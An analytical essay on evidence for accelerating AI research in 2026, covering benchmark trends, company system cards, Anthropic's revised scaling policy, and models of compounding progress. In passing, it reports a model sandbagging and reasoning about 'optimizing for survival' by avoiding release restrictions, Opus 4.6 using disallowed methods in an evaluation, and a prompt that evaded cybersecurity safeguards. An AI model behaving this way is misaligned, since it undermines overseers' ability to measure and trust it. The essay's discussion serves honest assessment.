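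The last clear change of speed on the index came around April 2024. Epoch found that progress nearly doubled then, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It connects this with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. The growth of METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came well over a year before the claim that recursive self-improvement had begun.

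By the autumn of 2026, progress had begun to look faster. In Epoch's re-estimated scores, the best model before 5 February scored about 157 and the best by mid-November scored 173, a gain of 16 points. The trend of 14 points a year would have produced a gain of 11 in that time, so progress was roughly one and a half times as fast as the trend. Most of the extra gain must have come after the summer. Opus 4.6, which ranked second of 155 models when it came out, had fallen to 37th of 240.

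METR also revised its tests in the autumn, adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

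Progress on tests may also be weak evidence of progress on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A doubling of METR's horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much more help a researcher is getting. The test results may still be right, because real tasks are messier and depend on knowledge that the tests leave out.

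### Anthropic's internal models

Public releases can also make progress look slower than it is, because companies use their best models before they sell them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main attempt to assess progress from a company's internal data. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data, including test results for unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

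The published part relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

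Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that this interpretation is no longer plausible once unreleased internal models are included.

Anthropic's models could improve faster without the frontier speeding up, because they started from behind. On Epoch's public scores, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026. In early October 2025, Anthropic's best model was still more than three points behind OpenAI's, and Fable 5 took the lead. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year between October 2025 and July 2026, close to the earlier trend.

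METR acknowledges that Anthropic's slow start may have inflated the estimate, and so may training that fits the tests too closely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Epoch's November scores suggest a similar figure, 1.5 times, for the whole frontier.

A speedup of 1.4 or even two times is large for an industry that was already moving quickly, but well short of Cowen's five to ten. METR also dates the faster pace at Anthropic from October 2025, four months before the launches that Cowen took as evidence of it.

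## What the companies' tests said about automating AI research

Anthropic's models may have improved about twice as fast after October 2025 as before, but this doesn't show how much of the research AI was doing. The system cards of 5 February contain more direct evidence. Each company had tested how close its new model came to doing the job of a member of its research staff, and each concluded that the model fell short. Anthropic expressed a good deal of doubt about this conclusion, while OpenAI expressed little.

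### Anthropic's threshold and its automated tests

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability thresholds at which the company promised stronger safeguards. The threshold closest to Opus 4.6's abilities was AI R&D-4, which Anthropic defined as the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not qualify, because the job also involves completing long projects reliably.

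The next threshold, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the rate at which more computing power and better methods improve AI models. A model with that ability would come close to creating an accelerating loop. AI R&D-4 falls well short of full recursive self-improvement, since nobody expects an entry-level researcher to design the next model alone. But a company could run thousands of copies of a model that reached AI R&D-4, so crossing even the lower threshold would be a very big change.

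Anthropic had built automated tests to show when a model was still below the AI R&D-4 threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. A model that can't do a junior researcher's exercises can't do the job, but a high score is much less informative, because a model can do well in the exercises and still be unable to run a project.

| Task | Pass mark | Expert time for that mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
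| Speed up a kernel | 100 times as fast | 1 to 8 hours | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 4 to 8 hours | 34 times |
| Build a harness that makes a weaker model better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 8 hours | 0.975 |
| Train the controller of a four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 21.99 |
| Forecast a time series (medium) | Error of 5.8 or less | 8 hours | 5.76 |
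| Forecast a time series (hard) | Error of 5.3 or less | Not stated | 5.86 (failed) |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of the complex tests | 40 hours | 65.8% (failed) |
| Do small versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | Not stated | 0.61 |

Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reports the best attempt, which makes a model look more dependable than it is. Opus 4.6 exceeded the threshold on the medium forecasting task in only one of the 30 attempts, but on the kernel task its average result was also above the threshold.

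For the kernel test, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about an hour to make the program 4 times as fast, eight hours for 200 times, and 40 hours for 300 times. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast with an experimental harness, but at best 190 times as fast with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model. If so, a model that is below the threshold at release could cross it later with a better harness and no new training.

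Speeding up a program also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can time each version and try again. Few research decisions can be measured so directly. Opus 4.6 also used methods that the instructions explicitly disallowed in two parts of a kernel evaluation. Anthropic believes that such problems don't affect its overall assessment of the model.

Opus 4.6 beat experts' marks on specialised exercises but did worse on a test for a lower threshold, which Anthropic calls a checkpoint. The test has 45 real software problems, which are fairly ordinary bug fixes, each likely to take a person more than an hour. The pass mark was half, and Opus 4.6 fell slightly short, solving 21.24 on average.

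Anthropic decided that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence and planned to stop using them. Opus 4.5 had already passed the research-project test, with a score of 0.604.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic instead based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on the harness and tools would more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

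Anthropic's headline result is 0 of 16, although five of the 16 respondents had first answered differently. The company contacted all five because several had given inconsistent answers. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it had raised their own productivity very little. Anthropic reports that each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

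This may well be right. Someone who thinks a model can't get through a week's work with help can't consistently think it could replace a colleague. But Anthropic mentions no such conversation with the other 11, some of whom might have had too high a threshold in mind. Correcting only the mistaken yeses lowers the count even if mistaken noes were just as common. Mowshowitz wondered whether the follow-up had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes.

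Mowshowitz also objected to the 50% cutoff in the question. If all 16 people had seen a 30% chance that the model was within three months of the threshold, the survey would still have produced 0 of 16. He thinks even a 10% chance means the company hasn't ruled the threshold out. Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many yes answers would settle the matter. It says only that it would expect many, across most or all areas of its research, if a model had reached AI R&D-4.

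Staff said Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", including a feel for simple solutions. They said it missed consequences of a change that no test covered, struggled to revise a plan when it got new information, and lost track of large codebases. It also couldn't handle a week-long task with typical ambiguity by itself, and didn't understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Several respondents still thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day with some human help.

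Anthropic's best evidence, which takes up only a few lines of the system card, comes from how its staff used Claude Code. The company found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model that fails such tasks can't fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, even if it writes very fast kernels. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks there were or give any examples.

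Survey respondents also estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, or eight times their previous output. The median was 100%, or a doubling, and the mean was 152%. The mean is higher because a few very high answers raise it without moving the median. If all 16 people answered and one of them said 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%.

The median better represents a typical employee, but all these figures are self-reported guesses. They are lower than in Anthropic's earlier surveys, which had concentrated on the heaviest users. This time the company included people from general research and maintenance, because heavy users may have the work that is easiest to automate. The larger survey in March, in which the median was about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, covered a different group of people, so the rise from two to four may partly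 reflect the change in respondents rather than how much more the newer model helped.

Nobody in the survey thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. For the people using these models to do AI research, and for many programmers outside the company, the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was at least as big a change as the release of Opus 4.6 in February.

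### OpenAI's two tests

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold for AI self-improvement called High, which OpenAI equates with a "performant mid-career research engineer". That is a more senior employee than the one in Anthropic's definition. Mowshowitz considers this threshold very demanding. He thinks that if a company could fully duplicate such an engineer, its models would soon reach the next level, Critical.

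OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests. The first, Monorepo-Bench, uses changes that people have made to a large body of OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI gives the agent the code from before a change and a person's description of what should change. The agent edits the files and succeeds only if the code then passes all of a set of tests it hasn't seen. GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

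The other test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some also affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to explain the cause, which might be a subtle bug or a strange measurement during training. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than GPT-5.2-Codex.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56% on Monorepo-Bench and 6% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the system card by the software vendor OwnYourAI. In its March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 8.33% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the best score of any model up to then. The models could therefore make most changes that a person had already specified, but could hardly ever find the cause of a problem that had held up a team for a day.

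OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself", so it seems strange that the model did no better than its predecessor on tests of AI research. The small drop on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 8.33% to 6%, is probably due to chance. The test has 20 problems, each worth five percentage points, so the difference is less than half a problem. If OpenAI ran each problem six times, for example, the scores would correspond to 10 and 7 successes in 120 attempts.

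The choice of problems partly explains why neither test showed a clear improvement, but chance does not. OpenAI picked the 20 problems because they had been hard for its staff, whereas most of the jobs it listed at launch are everyday engineering. An agent can handle everyday faults and still fail on nearly all of the worst ones.

The tests also measure only whether the model succeeds, and a model can become more useful without succeeding more often. Altman said on launch day that GPT-5.3-Codex needed less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks and produced each token more than 25% faster. Together these would cut the waiting time by at least 60%. Users could also correct the new model while it was working. An engineer will give a faster, more steerable agent more to do, even if it succeeds no more often when working alone.

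Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly a better model than GPT-5.2-Codex, so its weak scores made him ask whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Apollo Research had found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology, and that it had reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to examine the problems that the older model had solved and the newer one had not.

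Sandbagging probably doesn't explain the results on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Apollo found that GPT-5.4 sandbagged only when it had an explicit goal that gave it a reason to, and GPT-5.4 didn't beat GPT-5.2-Codex on the test either. More likely, the test's problems were still too hard for all of OpenAI's models.

The results are consistent with AI-assisted development but don't support the claim of an accelerating loop of self-improvement. Faster responses might still have produced such a loop, but OpenAI's tests don't measure whether they did.

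OpenAI also reported fewer tests of self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it credited with helping to create itself, than for the two earlier models. The card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, lists five of OpenAI's own tests under AI self-improvement and an outside evaluation by METR. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists four tests. One test missing from the GPT-5.3-Codex card is MLE-bench, in which models enter machine-learning competitions. OpenAI later said that infrastructure problems had prevented it from reporting a score.

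### Whether the companies could rule the thresholds out

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, called Anthropic's reliance on a survey "crazy" and said it went against the spirit of the company's original policy. Barnett thought the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development, and expected the same was true of OpenAI.

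Anthropic had loosened its policy over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. The promise was meant to prevent the situation Anthropic was in by February 2026, when it had models too capable for its tests to measure and no comparable tests to replace them.

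But the version in force in February would not have required a halt. It required a model that reached AI R&D-4 to have a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic published a report to that standard anyway on 10 February, five days after the release. Declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice.

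Anthropic's best defence is its openness, since a company that wanted to hide a weak argument would hardly have admitted as much as Anthropic did. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concedes that ruling out the AI R&D-4 threshold now takes assessments that are "more subjective than we would like". It says it promised risk reports for all clearly stronger models so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. The system card describes Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone" and says that models in the near future will very probably be able to cross the threshold. But the risk report's quality matters all the more because Anthropic also judged for itself whether the risks it described were acceptable.

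Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's decision as ad hoc but praised the company's openness. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, replied that the criticism applied at least as strongly to how OpenAI had judged GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy, its ability to pursue a goal by itself for a long time.

That judgement led The Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule High out. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's policy as also requiring safeguards, in that case, against the model acting on misaligned goals during internal use. OpenAI replied that its wording had been ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It was relying on proxies for that autonomy while it worked out how to measure it.

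Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He had praised OpenAI for assuming the worst about cybersecurity when it was unsure, and thought it should do the same for autonomy. He has a point, particularly since OpenAI was advertising the model for long-running tasks. OpenAI gave more of its reasons in its later card for GPT-5.4, including that staff who had watched GPT-5.3-Codex at work inside the company found it had limited ability to stay coherent and keep pursuing a goal.

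Outsiders had little time to check any of this. The UK AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, which Mowshowitz thought was enough only for limited automated tests. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo would have needed more time to work out what its good behaviour meant. The UK institute appears to have tested GPT-5.3-Codex manually for ten hours, during which it found a single prompt that could get around the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

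Sam Bowman of Anthropic answered the complaint about Apollo fairly, saying that the company had studied Opus 4.6 from more angles than anyone had ever studied a model and that two other outside organisations had contributed. But most of the outside work tested whether the models would deceive people or help with attacks. Neither system card reports an outside test of whether the model could do a researcher's job, so giving the same testers more days might not have helped much in judging whether the models had reached the thresholds.

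Chris Painter of METR said the whole field faced this difficulty. Models now get nearly full marks on almost any question-and-answer test, so evaluators must choose between quick surveys, which are unreliable, and randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, which are slow and expensive. He warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in", and asked whether society would then wait for proof that a danger was real before acting. A survey of 16 people is weak evidence for a decision of this size, but in February there was no good test that Anthropic could have run instead within a few weeks.

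### What happened to the thresholds

On 24 February, 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version that dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A model now reaches the threshold for AI research if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A separate threshold covers models that staff rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. This second threshold can apply long before a model can replace a researcher.

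The new research threshold concerns the speed of progress, so it fits the worry about recursive self-improvement much better than the old one did, but it is harder to test. A company can ask staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague, but to apply the new threshold it has to estimate how fast the whole field would move with the model's help.

Readers soon found Anthropic's new threshold ambiguous, and in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The median employee in the February survey had already reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6, so if the threshold had referred to productivity, Anthropic would have been at or near it on the day of publication.

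A doubled rate of progress wouldn't by itself show that a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, since a new method can also speed up progress, as reasoning models seem to have done in 2024. Anthropic would also have to judge that the model's own work could produce the speed-up.

Anthropic also gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, adds that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments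 if other developers didn't make similar ones.

Anthropic must have begun a rewrite of this length before 5 February, and the new policy is stricter in some respects. Both points weaken the suspicion, raised by the timing, that Anthropic removed a threshold because its models were about to cross it. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports must cover any unreleased model that it uses on a large scale for fully autonomous research, which is where recursive self-improvement would probably begin.

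OpenAI kept its definition of High. In March it again ruled out High, this time for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did slightly better than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench and much better on MLE-bench.

Anthropic's verdicts became more confident even as its models improved. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 still rates the risk from automated AI research as low and places the model "well below" its human researchers and engineers. In February, Anthropic had struggled to reach a similar verdict on Opus 4.6, a weaker model. But Opus 4.6 had to fall short of an entry-level researcher, while the later card compares the model with the company's researchers and engineers in general, many of whom are far more experienced. A model could match a new recruit, and so meet the old definition of AI R&D-4, while remaining well below most of the staff.

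## Whether AI help with AI research compounds

A model can speed up research without matching a researcher. A company could therefore have an accelerating loop even if it truthfully rated every model below its own staff in its system cards. Whether it has one depends on how much faster research goes when AI does part of the work, and on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

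### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 5 days and everything else still takes 50, so the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If coding takes up only 30 of the 100 days and becomes instant, the other 70 days remain, and the project goes 1.4 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

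1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Speeding up the same part further soon saves very little time. If AI made the coding in the first project a hundred times as fast instead of ten, the project would still take 50.5 days. Anthropic cited Amdahl's law in its June essay because human code review had become a bottleneck at the company, and staff were producing far more ideas than it could pursue.

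This arithmetic assumes that a project always needs the same mix of coding and other work. But when code is cheap, researchers may change the mix, for instance by building a tool they would never have had time for. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allowed for this in an estimate that starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The simplest version of the model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

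where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is a half and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

If code were useful only in a fixed proportion to other work, even instant coding could not have more than doubled the amount of code. Since the amount rose eightfold, researchers either found good uses for the extra code or wrote a lot they didn't need. Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. Staff at METR have used AI to build things nobody would have made by hand, like a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that much unneeded code, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimate to about two. Kwa's best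 guess is 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

Those figures are for researchers' productivity, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research about 1.8 times, and doubling its speed would require making them 3.5 times as productive. An eightfold increase in code might therefore less than double the speed of research.

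### The condition for compounding

A 1.8-fold speed-up could happen once, after which research continues at a faster but steady pace. Research will keep accelerating only if each gain speeds up the search for the next one by more than the difficulty of finding it increases.

Suppose a team takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling also produces a model that makes research 1.8 times as fast again, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5/1.8 = 10 months and the third just over eight. If each new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast again, the doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months. AI helps more with every model in both cases, but in the second case progress slows because the amount of research needed grows faster than the speed of research.

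Amdahl's law makes a 1.8-fold research speed-up hard to repeat. One model can achieve it by making coding ten times as fast. If its successor makes coding ten times as fast again, research speeds up by only another 9%, because little coding time is left to save. To match the first gain, the successor would have to take over other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. An accelerating loop therefore requires AI to keep spreading into new parts of research, which a rising share of code written by AI can't show.

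Progress can also accelerate without AI's help. Kwa says computing power for AI is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula amounts to a 1.6-fold increase in research input. Anyone looking for an accelerating loop has to separate its effects from those of added computing power.

### Ball's efficiency scenarios

In his Hyperdimensional essay of 5 February, Ball estimates the possible gains for his imaginary company, where 800 of the 1,000 technical staff work on efficiency. He starts from Amodei's remark that a company's research improves efficiency by about 400% a year. Ball treats this as a compute multiplier of 4 for a year of research, although a 400% improvement would strictly be a factor of five. He then sets out what automation might do to this figure.

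| Scenario | Ball's figure | Yearly multiplier | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 400% | 4 | 1 |
| People had already found most of the practical gains | 480% | 4.8 | 1.1 times |
| Automation doubles the figure | 800% | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Gains grow in step with ten times as many researchers | 4,000% | 40 | 2.7 times |

The last column is not from Ball, but follows from multiplying together the compute multipliers of successive years. Two years at a multiplier of 4 give 4 × 4 = 16, so a company that did two years' research in one would have a yearly multiplier of 16, not 8. For a yearly multiplier *m*, the pace of research is log *m* / log 4 times the old pace.

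Ball thought the multiplier of 40 was unlikely and called it an extreme outcome. It would mean progress at only 2.7 times the old pace. Research that went ten times as fast would have a yearly multiplier of 4^10, which is over a million. If better methods accounted for all of the improvement, METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast would correspond to a multiplier of 16, well above Ball's middle scenario.

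Outsiders would find it very difficult to tell whether his most modest scenario had come true. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If the rate before automation could have been anywhere from fourfold to sixfold a year, nobody could recognise a rate of 4.8-fold as an acceleration.

Each of these scenarios has one new rate that stays the same, so none is an accelerating loop as it stands. In a loop, the multiplier itself would keep rising, for instance from 4 to 8 to 16 in successive years. Ball argues that this might not last because AI research often has diminishing returns. He compares it to a car, which takes about twice as much energy to accelerate from 200 to 250 miles per hour as from 100 to 150.

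### Computing power

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI could automate their field for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

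The interviewed researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Some of the company researchers thought academics hadn't seen how fast the field was moving. Sceptics replied that companies with investors to please have a reason to exaggerate. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before that November's coding agents were released, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. They are therefore better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept each one.

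According to the argument about computing power, AI can easily produce ideas, but testing them takes chips, so ten times as many ideas are of little use to a company that can't run more experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% over the following week, and that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which suggests that chips were scarce.

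One reply is that companies keep buying chips, which is a good reason to expect fast progress but doesn't make that progress recursive. Ball pointed out in February that much larger data centres were about to open and that nobody had yet seen a model trained on the latest generation of chips.

A better reply is that researchers can find ways to get more from the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), where he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If better methods improve models more than larger training runs do, AI that helps find such methods is contributing to the main source of progress.

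But training the final model uses only part of a company's computing power, and finding the method may take many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The post shows that automated researchers had large gains to find, but not how many of them Claude found. It is therefore compatible with an accelerating loop but isn't evidence of one. Kaplan also writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which treats the strongest form of self-improvement as not having happened yet.

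Data may also be a limit, and one interviewee thought it determined how far self-improvement could go. Models can write some of their own training data, which works best in subjects like mathematics where software can check the answer. Ball gives the harder case of a robot that needs recordings of people doing physical work, which an AI doing research can't produce by itself.

### Judgement about what to try

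Many researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth the effort. One doctoral student interviewed by Field and colleagues said that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical. Two other interviewees thought that models would easily produce ideas, and that the difficulty would be in rejecting the bad ones.

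There is also a technical reason to expect judgement to lag behind coding. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, but Newsroom America notes that success can be hard to define or slow to confirm for something like a new research direction.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and, by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time.

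Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice could have been better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Always following Claude's advice would therefore help at some moments and hurt at others, and a researcher would need good judgement to tell which. The rise from 51% to 64% is still progress on a fixed set of cases.

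Anthropic also had teams of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

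On a test with no such scoring rule, models did much worse. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. The researchers could be wrong about some of the proposals, though, and the test can't show when they are.

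The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments. It separates the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time over five days. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the benchmark uses the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

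They measured how much chip time a model needed to match an expert's score. A model that needs 10 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If Opus 5.5 is on the trend line, the best models of early February would have had a multiplier of about 0.4, meaning they needed two and a half times as much chip time as the expert.

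The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both trends can be right if scores level off during a task. For example, if the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40, a slightly better model might reach 1 after 20 hours and finish at 1.05. Its final score would be only 5% higher, but its multiplier would be 2. Which measure matters more depends on what limits a company's research. If it is short of chips, a model that halves the cost of experiments is very valuable. If it is short of ideas that open up new lines of research, the modest gain in final scores is the better guide.

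When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that improvements in taste alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that the three-month doubling continues and carries over to real research, whereas their tasks give quick, clear feedback and people chose the problems. TasteVal is good evidence that AI is spreading from coding into the design of experiments, which an accelerating loop requires, but it is no evidence of full recursive self-improvement, in which the AI would also choose the problems.

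### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI but doesn't expect a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires that models keep improving themselves in a closed loop, that each model produces larger improvements than the last, and that no efficiency is lost along the way. He thinks friction will break all three assumptions, and he expects progress to look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

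He argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers balance many goals at once. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate there was great excitement about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

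Anthropic responds that most progress consists of many small improvements, which is the kind of work agents do well. The experiment on weak supervisors partly supports both sides. The agents did far better than people at raising one score, but the result did not carry over cleanly to production models, which is the gap Lambert describes.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and may manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. A model could assign the tasks instead, though Lambert thinks models will soon struggle to think of enough too. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so the ten-thousandth agent adds much less than the tenth. TasteVal can't test this, because its models run one experiment at a time.

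Finally, people will still decide who gets the chips. Lambert doesn't think this slows progress much, but it makes him doubt that a company would let AI run experiments worth billions of dollars from start to finish. This is a better argument against full recursive self-improvement than against an accelerating loop, since people stay in charge of the loop anyway.

Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, and he pointed out that patents per person peaked in the second half of the 19th century. This supports the idea that improvements get harder to find, but compounding also depends on how fast the number and quality of researchers grow, and automation could raise both far more quickly than universities ever did. Determining whether AI help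 compounds therefore also requires measuring how much AI helps.

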